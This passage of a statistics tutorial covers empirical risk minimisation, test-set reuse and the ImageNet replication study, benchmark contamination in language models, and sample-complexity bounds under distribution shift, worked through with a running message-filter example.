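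Haussler had counted examples, whereas Kearns and colleagues asked how long the computation takes. Take filters that block a message when it meets every condition on some list, such as "contains a link" and "has no greeting". If a perfect list exists, we can easily find a consistent one by starting with all possible conditions and deleting each one that some message marked "block" violates. If no list is perfect, Kearns and colleagues gave strong evidence that no fast method can reliably find a list close to the best. The engineer with 2^20 filters and 10,000 messages can try every filter in about ten billion checks. With 100 switches there are 2^100 filters, far too many to try, which leaves no practical way to run ERM.

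### Is ERM the best method?

In the worst case over all P, ERM needs no more examples than any other method, up to a constant factor, and for a long time this seemed to settle whether ERM is optimal. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) treats the best rule's risk τ as a parameter, as in the table above, and proves that ERM, like any other method that must return a rule from H, can have an excess risk larger than necessary by a factor of about sqrt(ln(1/τ)).

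The example has about d/τ possible inputs. Every rule in H labels exactly d of them −1, but the correct label is always +1. A rule's risk is therefore the total probability of the d inputs it labels −1, so a learner restricted to H must work out from the sample which inputs are rarest. Without that restriction, a learner can predict +1 everywhere, with zero risk.

Hanneke and colleagues' method looks for two near-optimal rules that often disagree. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Those disagreements account for much of the two rules' total error, so the best achievable risk is lower on the remaining inputs, where they agree. The method repeats this step on the remaining inputs, then trains one rule for the inputs on which some pair disagreed and another for the rest. Its error bound matches the known lower bound except when τ is very small. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*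 (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) closes this gap with a learner that is optimal up to a constant at every τ.

None of this should worry the engineer much. The factor is 2.1 at τ = 1% and 1.5 at τ = 10%. The theorem of Mathiasen and colleagues has a constant of 200 million, so it guarantees nothing for 10,000 messages. The factor doesn't contradict the finite-class bound above. In the example, ln|H| is roughly d × ln(1/τ), so a bound in terms of ln|H| already includes the factor.

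Hanneke and Xu (2025) showed in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* that, for a finite class and any fixed P, ERM's expected excess risk eventually falls exponentially in n. This is because a finite class has a smallest positive gap between the risk of the best rule and that of the others. If that gap is 1% for the message filter, then beyond 351,000 messages, every further 46,000 or so cut the bound on the chance of a wrong choice by a factor of ten. The 1/√n rate instead allows P to change with n, so the coins can be closer to fair when the sample is larger. For infinite classes of finite VC dimension, Hanneke and Xu found that the excess risk shrinks faster than 1/√n for each fixed P, though possibly only slightly faster. The engineer doesn't know the gap, so can't use the exponential rate to calculate a guarantee for a contract.

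The coins also relied on customers who disagree about the same message. Plain ERM can do just as badly when every message has one right label but H lacks the rule that gets them all right. Suppose there are only two messages, one that makes up 50.5% of P and has the label "pass", and one that makes up the other 49.5% and has the label "block". H again contains only the filters that pass everything or block everything. ERM's choice depends on the same coin as before, so it still needs about 27,000 examples. A learner that remembers labels has almost certainly seen both messages after ten examples, and once it has, it makes no errors.

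*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this combination of ERM and memory, which gives the recorded label for any input in the sample and follows ERM's rule elsewhere. Let K be the largest number of inputs on which two rules in H disagree. If K is finite, the number of examples needed grows like K^(1/3)/ε, up to logarithmic factors and terms in d and δ, and for some classes no method can do better. If K is infinite, the 1/ε² requirement remains, as Ben-David and Ruth Urner showed in 2014. This is because no learner can distinguish labels that follow no pattern from coin tosses when they are spread over so many inputs that none appears twice.

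For two rules, Ben-David and colleagues give explicit constants. At 1% excess risk and δ = 0.05, their bound is about 28,400 examples if the rules disagree on 1,000 inputs, compared with 87,600 from Hoeffding's inequality. The Hoeffding bound is smaller if the rules disagree on more than roughly 53,000 inputs. Memory therefore helps a filter that repeatedly sees the same few thousand bulk messages, but does little for one whose messages are nearly all new.

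## The rebuilt ImageNet test set

Most people who compare models have a few finished ones and a *held-out test set*, a set of labelled examples that nobody used for training. This too is a finite-class problem. The models are the rules, so |H| is the number of models, k, however many parameters each has. If the test set has m examples from P, the uniform bound from the previous case becomes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

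every model's test error is within sqrt(ln(2k/δ) / (2m)) of its risk under P.

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main benchmark for image classifiers. Its held-out set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.6 percentage points for one model, 1.03 for 1,000 models and 1.3 for a million.

A model's error on held-out photographs reliably estimates its risk only if two conditions hold. The model must not depend on those photographs, but researchers see the scores of earlier models before they design the next one. The photographs of interest must also come from P, the distribution of the held-out photographs. A filter's error rate on held-out messages from P, for example, is a poor guide to its risk under a different distribution Q.

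### New photographs for an old benchmark

One way to check both conditions is to collect a new test set using the original procedure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images in ten classes, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), and accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points. They extended the experiment to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

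They drew candidates from the original sources. For ImageNet, they took only photographs uploaded to the photo site Flickr at about the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace saw grids of 48 photographs and picked those that showed a named class. The share of workers who pick a photograph is its *selection frequency*. The team then sampled ten photographs per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the originals. The new sets had 10,000 photographs for ImageNet and 2,000 images for CIFAR-10.

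| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. A straight line fits the relation between old and new accuracy well, with a slope of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, so each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with more than one extra point on the new ones.

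### Sampling, reuse and shift

Let P be the distribution behind the original photographs and Q the one behind the new ones. The rise in a model's error then has three parts:

new error − old error = (new error − R_Q) + (R_Q − R_P) + (R_P − old error).

The first part is sampling error on the new test set. Nobody had tuned a model on these photographs, so the finite-class bound applies. With 10,000 photographs and 65 models, roughly the number in the experiment, it limits the sampling error to 2.0 points for all the models at once. That leaves at least nine of the eleven points to explain.

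The second part is distribution shift, and the third is the effect of reuse. If researchers have adapted their models to the old test photographs, the models' error on those photographs understates R_P, the risk under P. Nobody knows R_P, so no measurement on a single model can separate the two parts.

Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning on the same photographs, so if reuse had inflated the scores, they should have lost the most on new photographs, but they tended to lose less. This does not rule out every effect of reuse. Recht and colleagues point out that a loss of the same size for all models would not show up in the comparison.

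They also had direct evidence that small changes in Q matter. They built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. One contained the ten most often selected photographs in each class, and average accuracy on it was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. The other contained photographs with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and accuracy on it was 3.2 points lower, compared with 11.8 points lower on the set with matched frequencies. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. For the filter that errs on 1% of kind A and 30% of kind B, accuracy would drop by 11.8 points if kind B's share rose from 5% to 46%.

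A toy model in the same paper shows how a shift can lower every score and keep the order. Give each photograph a difficulty τ and each model a skill s, and suppose that the model is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

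Φ((s − μ) / sqrt(σ² + 1)).

Accuracy increases with skill whatever μ and σ are, so the models keep their ranking. The best ImageNet model's accuracy of 82.9% is Φ(0.95), and AlexNet's 56.5% is Φ(0.16). Raising μ with σ unchanged subtracts the same amount from 0.95 and 0.16. Subtracting 0.34 predicts accuracies of 72.9% and 43.0%, close to the measured 72.2% and 44.0%. The predicted gap between the two models is 29.9 points, up from 26.4, so harder photographs alone can produce a slope above one.

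### When earlier scores shape later models

The one-point figure for ImageNet assumes that all 1,000 models were fixed before anyone looked at a score. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with *adaptive* analysis, in which the i-th model may depend on the test results of the first i − 1. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that ideally the test set stays in a "vault" until the end, because a model built using earlier test scores is no longer independent of the test data.

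Reusing held-out data to build a classifier can greatly inflate its score on that data. Suppose an engineer submits 1,000 filters that label messages by coin toss and learns each one's score on 10,000 held-out messages. The engineer reverses every filter that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. The filters now beat chance on the held-out messages by an average of about 0.4 percentage points, and combining these small advantages gives the vote a score of about 60%. On new messages, the vote is right half the time.

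For 1,001 filters fixed in advance, the bound would have allowed an error of 2.3 points, but the error here is 10 points. That bound doesn't apply because the scores determined which of 2^1000 possible votes became the final filter. Putting 2^1000 into the formula gives a bound of 18.7 points, which is larger than the actual error. In the worst case, then, adaptive reuse replaces the logarithm of the number of submissions in the formula with the number itself.

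Researchers do not normally behave like this engineer, and Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why ImageNet held up despite reuse. The first is that researchers may habitually build only on clear improvements, so that little information about the test set reaches the next design. The Ladder, an algorithm by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, protects competitions in a similar way by reporting a new score only if it clearly beats the best so far. The second is that standard training methods can produce far fewer models than the parameter settings would suggest. Many of the CIFAR-10 networks made the same errors, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives evidence that such similarity reduces the harm from reuse.

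### Reuse without shift

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner test of test-set reuse. It splits each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout, and a private part, whose scores decide the winner. The split is normally random, so the two parts have the same distribution and any systematic difference between the scores must come from reuse.

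*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private test scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. In one insurance competition with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public examples, the top tenth of submissions scored about one point lower on the private examples. That drop is within the 1.1 points that the finite-class bound allows for the same number of models fixed in advance, with no adaptation to the public scores.

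Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had much larger gaps. One did not have a random split, and the other four had very little test data, such as 90 public examples or recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples. They also found more small discrepancies than random splitting should produce, so some overfitting probably occurred.

These results still shape the debate seven years later, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes them as a deep surprise. More recent experiments also find small effects. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches over training settings, such as the learning rate, and in about 60% of them found no sign that the search had replaced an earlier setting with one that does worse on new data. Fregonara, Viering and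 van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and chose settings either on validation data, as textbooks advise, or directly on the test set.

Choosing settings on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. When every model had this advantage, the ranking stayed the same on three of the five datasets, and one adjacent pair of models swapped places on each of the other two. However, Fregonara and colleagues drew all 30 candidate settings at random before seeing any score. For each trained model, these settings form a class of 30 fixed in advance, which the ordinary bound already covers. They acknowledge that methods which learn from earlier results could overfit more.

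### Why the new photographs were harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later disputed how much of the ImageNet drop reflects a weakness in the models. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, they found a flaw in the matching of selection frequencies. If nine out of ten workers pick a photograph from ImageNet, whose creators had already removed most doubtful photographs, it is probably a clear one. A photograph with the same score that comes straight from Flickr is more likely to be a mediocre one that scored well by chance. Matching the noisy scores therefore makes the new set's photographs less clear, on average, than the original's.

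To check this, Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one, whereas the original experiment had found a slightly higher frequency for the new set. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

The correction weakens one argument against reuse as a cause of the accuracy drop. The slope falls to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the data no longer rule out mildly diminishing returns. Engstrom and colleagues cannot say how the remaining 3.6 points divide between reuse, shift and noise they did not model. If reuse caused all 3.6, its effect would be more than three times what the bound allows for 1,000 models fixed in advance.

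Another explanation for the drop in accuracy is that many photographs show more than one thing. A picture of a desk with a laptop and a mug has several right answers, but the standard score accepts only one. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, found more than one valid label for about 48% of the new photographs and 16% of the old ones. Across 315 models, accuracy dropped by roughly 6 to 14 points under the standard score and 0 to 11 when any valid label counted as correct.

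The 48% and 16% come from two different relabelling projects, so part of the contrast may come from how the annotators worked. An earlier study that checked 1,000 photographs from each set found a much smaller difference, 34.4% against 30.0%. Anzaku and colleagues also find that some of the drop remains after they account for the number of labels. There is still a good case that shift is the main cause, but much of that shift seems to be in how clear the photographs are and how they were labelled.

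### Fresh questions for language models

For language models, the independence condition can fail before anyone looks at a score. Test questions circulate on the web, so a model's training text may include them with their answers. The bound then fails even for a single model, which can score well by reproducing those answers, just as the papaya rule does by looking up recorded verdicts.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) followed the example of the ImageNet experiment in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Accuracy fell by up to 8 points, though leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost little or nothing. The new problems do not seem to have been harder, because people given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.36 new problems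 and 4.07 old ones. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, also did about equally well on both sets. With 1,205 problems, the bound allows a sampling error of 3.9 points for a single model, so a smaller drop for one model could be sampling error. Zhang and colleagues rely more on the fact that some families of models do worse on the new problems at almost every size.

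Since then, direct evidence of leakage has grown. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, in a public training corpus. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small language models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100 copies.

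The effect on rankings varies. When *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions, accuracy changed but the order of the models largely held, as on ImageNet. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports larger effects on 89 programming tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code, where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops alone do not prove memorisation, because the bound allows a sampling error of up to 14 points for one model on 89 tasks and the changed tasks may be harder.

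The same paper has stronger evidence from base models, which are trained only to predict text. After answering a test question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, word for word. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This correction is harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions unaided. The ranking on ImageNet survived because every model's score fell by about the same amount on the new photographs, whereas leakage can raise one model's score and leave its competitors' almost unchanged.

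## Test inputs that were rare in training

On ImageNet, researchers could measure the shift only after collecting new photographs. In the message filter example, we know the shift exactly because kind B makes up 5% of the training messages and all of the test messages. Suppose again that one of the 2^20 filters labels every message of both kinds correctly. We want to know how much the classical bound worsens when training messages come from P and test messages come from Q.

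### The proof with badness defined under Q

Let f be the perfect filter. Labels follow f under both distributions, so P and Q differ only in how often each message turns up. The *density ratio bound* C limits that difference. It is the smallest number such that, for every event E,

Q(E) ≤ C × P(E).

Kind B messages are twenty times as common under Q as under P, and kind A messages never occur under Q, so C = 20 for the filter.

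Now call a rule bad if its risk under Q, and not its risk under P, exceeds the target error ε. The inputs that a rule h gets wrong form an event, so the definition of C applies to them:

R_Q(h) ≤ C × R_P(h).

Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, use this inequality to show that a class that is learnable without a shift stays learnable when C is finite. For a finite class we can read off the cost. A bad rule has a risk under P of more than ε/C, so it labels all n training examples correctly with probability at most e^(−εn/C). The rest of the classical proof goes through as before and gives

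ε = C(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent rule has a risk under Q of at most this ε. For the filter, ε = 20 × 16.86/10,000 ≈ 0.034. The engineer can therefore promise an error of at most 3.4% when the test messages are all of kind B, compared with 0.17% when they come from P. Promising 1% takes about 33,700 training messages when the test messages are all of kind B, and 1,686 when they come from P.

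The proof needs the perfect rule to belong to H. Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner showed in 2012 that it is not enough for P and Q to share their labels, using a problem where C is only 2. Suppose there are a trillion possible messages, half labelled "block" and half "pass", with no pattern to the labels. P is uniform over all of them, Q is uniform over one of the two halves, and H contains only the filters that pass everything or block everything. One of these filters is perfect under Q, but both have a risk of 1/2 under P. The training labels don't show which half Q covers, and unlabelled test messages help only if one of them also appears in the training sample. For 1% error and a failure probability of 0.05, Ben-David and Urner's theorem implies that a learner needs at least about 940,000 training and unlabelled test messages in total.

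Pagnoni and colleagues object that this problem is just as hard without a shift. That is true for a learner that must reproduce a trillion arbitrary labels. But choosing the better of two rules is easy without a shift, and here a shift with C = 2 makes it hard. The proof above does not apply because neither rule is perfect under P.

### Effective sample size

The bound for n training examples from P equals the bound for n/C examples from Q, so n/C is the *effective sample size*. Amortila and colleagues interpret the corresponding term in regression the same way. For the filter, n/C is 500, the expected number of kind B messages among the 10,000.

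This is no coincidence. If Q(E) ≤ C × P(E) for every event, then P(E) − Q(E)/C is never negative, and for C above 1 we can write P as a mixture:

P = (1/C) × Q + (1 − 1/C) × P′,

where P′ is some other distribution. For the filter, P′ is the distribution of kind A messages. Drawing an example from P is therefore the same as drawing from Q with probability 1/C and from P′ otherwise. On average, n/C of the training examples are genuine draws from Q, hidden among the rest.

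When a perfect rule exists, plain ERM gets the full benefit of the hidden examples from Q without identifying them or using any information about Q. A rule that is consistent with the whole sample is also consistent with the hidden examples, and the other examples can only eliminate more candidates.

### Why the factor C is needed

The earlier example with one rare message shows that the factor is not an artefact of the proof. Let Q produce that message with probability just over 1%, as before, but let P produce it only a twentieth as often. A learner that has not seen the message must guess its label. Keeping the probability of missing it below 5% now takes about 6,000 training messages, compared with about 300 without the shift.

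Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, prove a general result of this kind for learners that see the labels of positive examples only. For example, a company that shows people an advert learns that those who respond are interested, but learns nothing definite about the others. The people who respond may also be unrepresentative of everyone who is interested. Let C measure the mismatch between these two groups, and let d be the VC dimension of the class. The learner needs a number of positive examples proportional to C(d + ln(1/δ))/ε, even with unlimited unlabelled examples. This lower bound holds in the worst case for every class with VC dimension at least 2, and a simple learner matches it to within a logarithmic factor. For regression, Amortila and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the term C ln(|H|/δ)/n is optimal.

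These are worst-case results over all pairs of distributions with a given C. For a particular pair, C can greatly overstate the difficulty, and much of the work on this topic is about finding a tighter measure.

### An infinite ratio on a tiny region

The density ratio bound takes the worst event, however improbable that event is. Suppose that one test message in a thousand is of a new kind N, which never occurs in training:

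| Kind of message | Share of P | Share of Q | Ratio of Q to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 5% | 99.9% | 19.98 |
| N | 0% | 0.1% | infinite |

C is now infinite and the bound is useless, although 99.9% of the test messages are of a kind that the filter has seen. The *weight ratio* r avoids this by leaving out events too rare to matter. At a target error of ε, r is the smallest value of P(E)/Q(E) over all events E with Q(E) ≥ ε. Aaronson and colleagues take the definition from a 2012 paper by Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner. The weight ratio is at most 1, because the event that contains every input has a ratio of 1, and it is at least 1/C.

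The proof needs nothing more than this. If a rule's risk under Q exceeds ε, the set of inputs it gets wrong is one of the events that r covers, so its risk under P is at least rε. Putting rε where the classical proof has ε gives

n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (rε).

Aaronson and colleagues make the same substitution in Blumer and colleagues' theorem for infinite classes.

In the example with ε = 1%, kind N contributes at most 0.1 percentage points to the probability of any event that has probability at least 1% under Q. At least nine tenths of that probability therefore comes from kind B, so r = 0.9 × 0.05/0.999 = 0.045. The engineer needs about 37,400 training messages for 1% error, compared with 33,700 without kind N. With 10,000 messages, the bound on the error is 0.035 instead of 0.034. The chosen filter may mislabel every message of kind N, but that adds only 0.1 percentage points to its error.

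The number of training messages needed depends on the target. At a target of 0.1%, kind N is itself one of the events that count, so r is zero and no number of training messages is enough.

One could also limit an average of the density ratio instead of its maximum. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, worked out what this costs. The best-known measure in the family they study, the χ²-divergence, depends on the average square of the density ratio under P. For the filter, the ratio is 20 on 5% of the training messages and 0 on the rest, so its average square is 20. Suppose the engineer knew only that this average is at most 20, and not that Q consists of kind B. Q could then concentrate on exactly the rare messages that the chosen filter gets wrong. By their formula, a filter with a small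 risk p under P can have a risk under Q of up to

p + sqrt(19p(1 − p)).

At p = 0.0017 this is 18%, compared with 3.4% for the known shift. To guarantee 1%, the engineer would need about 3.2 million messages. The requirement grows like 1/ε², the usual rate when no rule in the class is perfect, even though a perfect rule exists here. If the limit applies to the average k-th power of the ratio, the requirement grows like 1/ε^(k/(k−1)), which approaches 1/ε as k increases and the average becomes more like a maximum. Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that, for each fixed k, no learner can improve on these requirements by more than a constant factor.

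### Only the rules' errors matter

C and r are both defined over all sufficiently probable events, but the proof uses them only for error sets, the sets of inputs on which some rule in H is wrong. Mansouri and Ben-David therefore define their weight ratio over sets of inputs on which two rules in H disagree. These include every error set because the perfect rule is in H.

The difference can be very large. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, describe rules that divide space by a plane through the origin. Training inputs are spread evenly over one sphere around the origin, and test inputs over a larger one. The spheres share no points, so C is infinite. But a plane through the origin gives a point and its scaled-up copy the same label, so every rule has the same risk under P and Q. Some message filters behave like this. If a filter adds up a positive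 or negative score for each word and blocks a message when the total is above zero, pasting every message twice doubles the totals but changes none of the filter's decisions. An engineer could train on single messages and test on doubled ones without any loss of accuracy.

To capture this, Hanneke and Kpotufe compare risks directly. A number ρ > 0 is a *transfer exponent* from P to Q if there is a constant K such that every rule h in H satisfies

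(excess risk of h under Q)^ρ ≤ K × (excess risk of h under P).

When a perfect rule exists, excess risk is simply risk. At ρ = 1, the constant K does the job of C but has to cover only the mistakes that rules in H can make. At larger ρ, a rule with a small risk under P can have a much larger risk under Q. A bad rule's risk under P is then only guaranteed to exceed ε^ρ/K, and the finite-class proof gives

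n = K(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε^ρ.

In the spam-score example with 2^20 cut-offs, suppose few training messages score close to the correct cut-off, so that a cut-off a small distance t from it mislabels a share t of the test messages but only t² of the training messages. The density ratio grows without limit near the correct cut-off, so C is infinite, but the transfer exponent is 2, with K = 1. To guarantee an error of at most 1% under Q, the engineer needs an error of at most 0.01% under P, which takes about 168,600 training messages. With 10,000, the bound on the error under Q is the square root of 0.0017, or 4.1%. About 410 labelled test messages would give the same bound.

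The effective sample size is therefore no longer proportional to n. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) gives it as n^(1/ρ), ignoring constants and the size of the class. At ρ = 2, doubling the effective sample size takes four times as much training data.

Transfer can be much easier in one direction than in the other. If the engineer trained on Q and tested on P, a filter with a risk of 0.17% in training would mislabel only about three test messages in a million. The transfer exponent in this direction is 1/2. Hanneke and Kpotufe call an exponent below 1 *super-transfer*, because the training data are then more useful than the same number of examples from the test distribution. Here the training messages are concentrated near the correct cut-off, so they locate it more precisely. A company with a limited labelling budget therefore has good reason to start with borderline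 messages.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also study the case where the learner has labelled examples from both distributions. In the worst case, the best achievable rate is the better of the two rates the samples would give separately, so an engineer who knew which sample was more informative could discard the other. Trying to find out by comparing the two resulting filters on a few held-out test messages brings back the slow 1/√n rate. Hanneke and Kpotufe's method instead takes the rules that are close to the best on one sample and looks among them for one that does well on the other. It comes within logarithmic factors of the best rate without knowing ρ.

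This depends on the type of class. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) studies regression where the true function is only known to be smooth, and finds cases where combining the two samples gives a faster rate than either one alone. Work on that problem uses a related exponent, which compares the probabilities that P and Q give to small balls around each input. Zamolodtchikov points out that this exponent becomes infinite when the inputs are unbounded, and replaces it with the average of a negative power of the training density over the test inputs, which measures how much of Q lies where training data are sparse.

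Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, show another way in which C can be too pessimistic. Suppose the quantity to predict is the sum of a simple function of one feature and a complicated function of another. For a message, these might be the sender's country and the text. If the mix of countries changes a lot and the text changes little, C for the two features together is large. But ERM learns the simple part accurately from few examples, so there is little error there for the shift to magnify. Their bound on the test error is

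2 × (C × error of the simple part + C′ × total error),

where both errors are training risks and C′ is the density ratio bound for the text alone. Suppose C = 20, C′ = 1.5, the total error is 0.002 and the simple part accounts for 0.0001 of it. The standard bound is then 0.04 and the new one is 0.01. The result requires that the true function really is such a sum and that the class of complicated functions is rich enough to absorb certain errors in the simple part. Their experiments in image recognition and in learning from demonstrations, where neither condition is guaranteed, also found that neural networks coped better with shifts in simple features than in complex ones.

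### Adding instead of multiplying

There is a second way to convert a risk under P into a risk under Q. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to one event. A rule's error set is one event, so

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + the total variation distance between P and Q.

The version by Pagnoni and colleagues has twice the distance, but the factor of two is unnecessary. This inequality doesn't require a perfect rule, a shared labelling or a finite C.

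For the message filter, the event "the message is of kind A" has probability 0.95 under P and 0 under Q, so the distance is 0.95. The bound on the filter's error is 0.0017 + 0.95, or about 95%, which is higher than the 50% error of random guessing. More training data barely lowers this bound, because the distance does not depend on n. With a million messages, the multiplicative bound falls to 0.03%, while the additive bound stays at about 95%.

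The additive bound is better when the shift affects only a small share of the messages, however drastically those messages change. If 99.9% of test messages came from P and 0.1% were of the new kind N, C would be infinite, but the total variation distance would be only 0.001, giving a bound of 0.0027. The example in the table needed a combination of the two bounds, which multiplies the training risk by about 20 to cover kind B and adds 0.001 for kind N, giving 0.035.

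Much of the theory of distribution shift uses refined versions of this distance that consider only the errors of rules in H. These are smaller than the total variation distance but can have the same defect. In an example from Hanneke and Kpotufe, spam scores are uniform between 0 and 2 in training and between 0 and 1 at test time, and the correct cut-off is 0.5. A cut-off of 1 mislabels a quarter of the training messages and half of the test messages, so even the refined distance is 25%, and an additive bound can never fall below that. But no cut-off's risk under Q is more than twice its risk under P, so with 2^20 cut-offs and 10,000 messages the multiplicative bound is 0.34%.

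The refined distances range over every rule in H, including poor ones that ERM would almost never choose. Restricting them to rules with small risk under P removes most of the problem here. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that even the restricted distances cannot capture super-transfer, because they treat errors under P and Q symmetrically.

### The same conversion without a perfect rule

Suppose now that customers disagree about messages, so that no filter is perfect. To keep the conversion simple, assume that the share of customers who want any given message is the same under P and Q, and that H contains a filter h* that gives every message its more popular label. Any other filter's excess risk is then a sum over the messages on which it differs from h*. Each term is the probability of the message multiplied by the extra chance of being wrong about it. No term is negative, and moving from P to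 Q multiplies each one by at most C, so

excess risk under Q ≤ C × excess risk under P.

To guarantee an excess risk of ε under Q, the engineer has to reach ε/C under P. In the zero-error case, dividing the target by C multiplied the required number of examples by C, because the requirement was proportional to 1/ε. The Hoeffding bound is proportional to 1/ε², so the same step now multiplies it by C²:

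n = 2C²(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / ε².

For the filter, C² is 400, so the bound requires about 140 million messages for 1% excess risk, compared with 351,000 without a shift. With 10,000 messages, the bound on excess risk is 20 × 0.059 = 1.18, which is vacuous because excess risk cannot exceed 1.

How close the factor comes to C² depends on the noise. If at least 60% of customers agree about every message, a filter that differs from h* on a share q of the messages has an excess risk of at least 0.2q. The random fluctuations in the comparison between the filter and h* shrink along with q, so the required number of examples grows like 1/ε, and the factor is C again. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe the cases in between with a noise parameter β between 0 and 1. In their rates, at a transfer exponent of 1, the factor is C^(2−β), so C² applies when customers are almost evenly split on many messages.

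Even then, the conversion can overstate the number of messages needed. An engineer who trained only on kind B messages would need 351,000 of them for 1% excess risk, and a sample of about 7 million messages from P contains that many. The conversion's figure is 20 times larger because the engineer judges filters on all the messages. If a perfect filter exists, the kind A messages can only eliminate more candidates. With noisy labels, chance errors on the kind A messages, which make up 95% of the total, can outweigh a real difference between two filters on kind B.

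## Rare test inputs and an imperfect hypothesis class

Chance errors on kind A messages average out as the sample grows, but systematic errors do not. When no rule in H is exactly right, small systematic errors on kind A can determine which rule ERM picks, however many messages the company collects.

To show this, the filter has to return a number. Suppose each of the 2^20 rules now gives every message a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the share of customers who want to block it. Write f*(x) for the true share, which is the same under P and Q. A label is 1 for "block" and 0 for "pass", and ERM minimises the average squared difference between score and label. In this section, the risk of a rule h measures its distance from the truth:

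R_Q(h) = the average of (h(x) − f*(x))² when x comes from Q,

and R_P(h) is the same with P in place of Q. The expected squared loss against the labels is larger, because customers disagree, but under any one distribution the difference is the same for every rule.

Amortila and colleagues assume that H contains a rule h₀ whose score is close to the truth at every single input:

|h₀(x) − f*(x)| ≤ s for every x.

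This is *pointwise misspecification* at level s, and s = 0 means H contains the true function. Because the limit holds for each message separately, the rule h₀ in H has risk at most s² under any distribution, including that of the test messages.

### The error that more data cannot remove

For ERM's choice ĥ, Amortila and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_Q(ĥ) ≤ C × (3s² + 56(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (3n)).

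The proof applies Bernstein's inequality to the difference between each rule's loss and the loss of h₀. This shows that the bracketed expression bounds ĥ's risk under P. The density ratio bound C then turns this into a bound on ĥ's risk under Q, as it did when a perfect rule existed.

With s = 0.05 and C = 20, the part of the bound that depends on n falls from 0.63 for 10,000 messages to 0.0063 for a million. The other part stays at 0.15.

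The factor 3 is slack in the proof. With unlimited data, ERM returns the rule with the lowest risk under P, which is at most s² because h₀ has risk at most s². The risk of the returned rule under Q is then at most Cs², or 0.05. But the risk of h₀ under Q is at most 0.0025, so ERM may return a rule with twenty times the risk of one it could have chosen.

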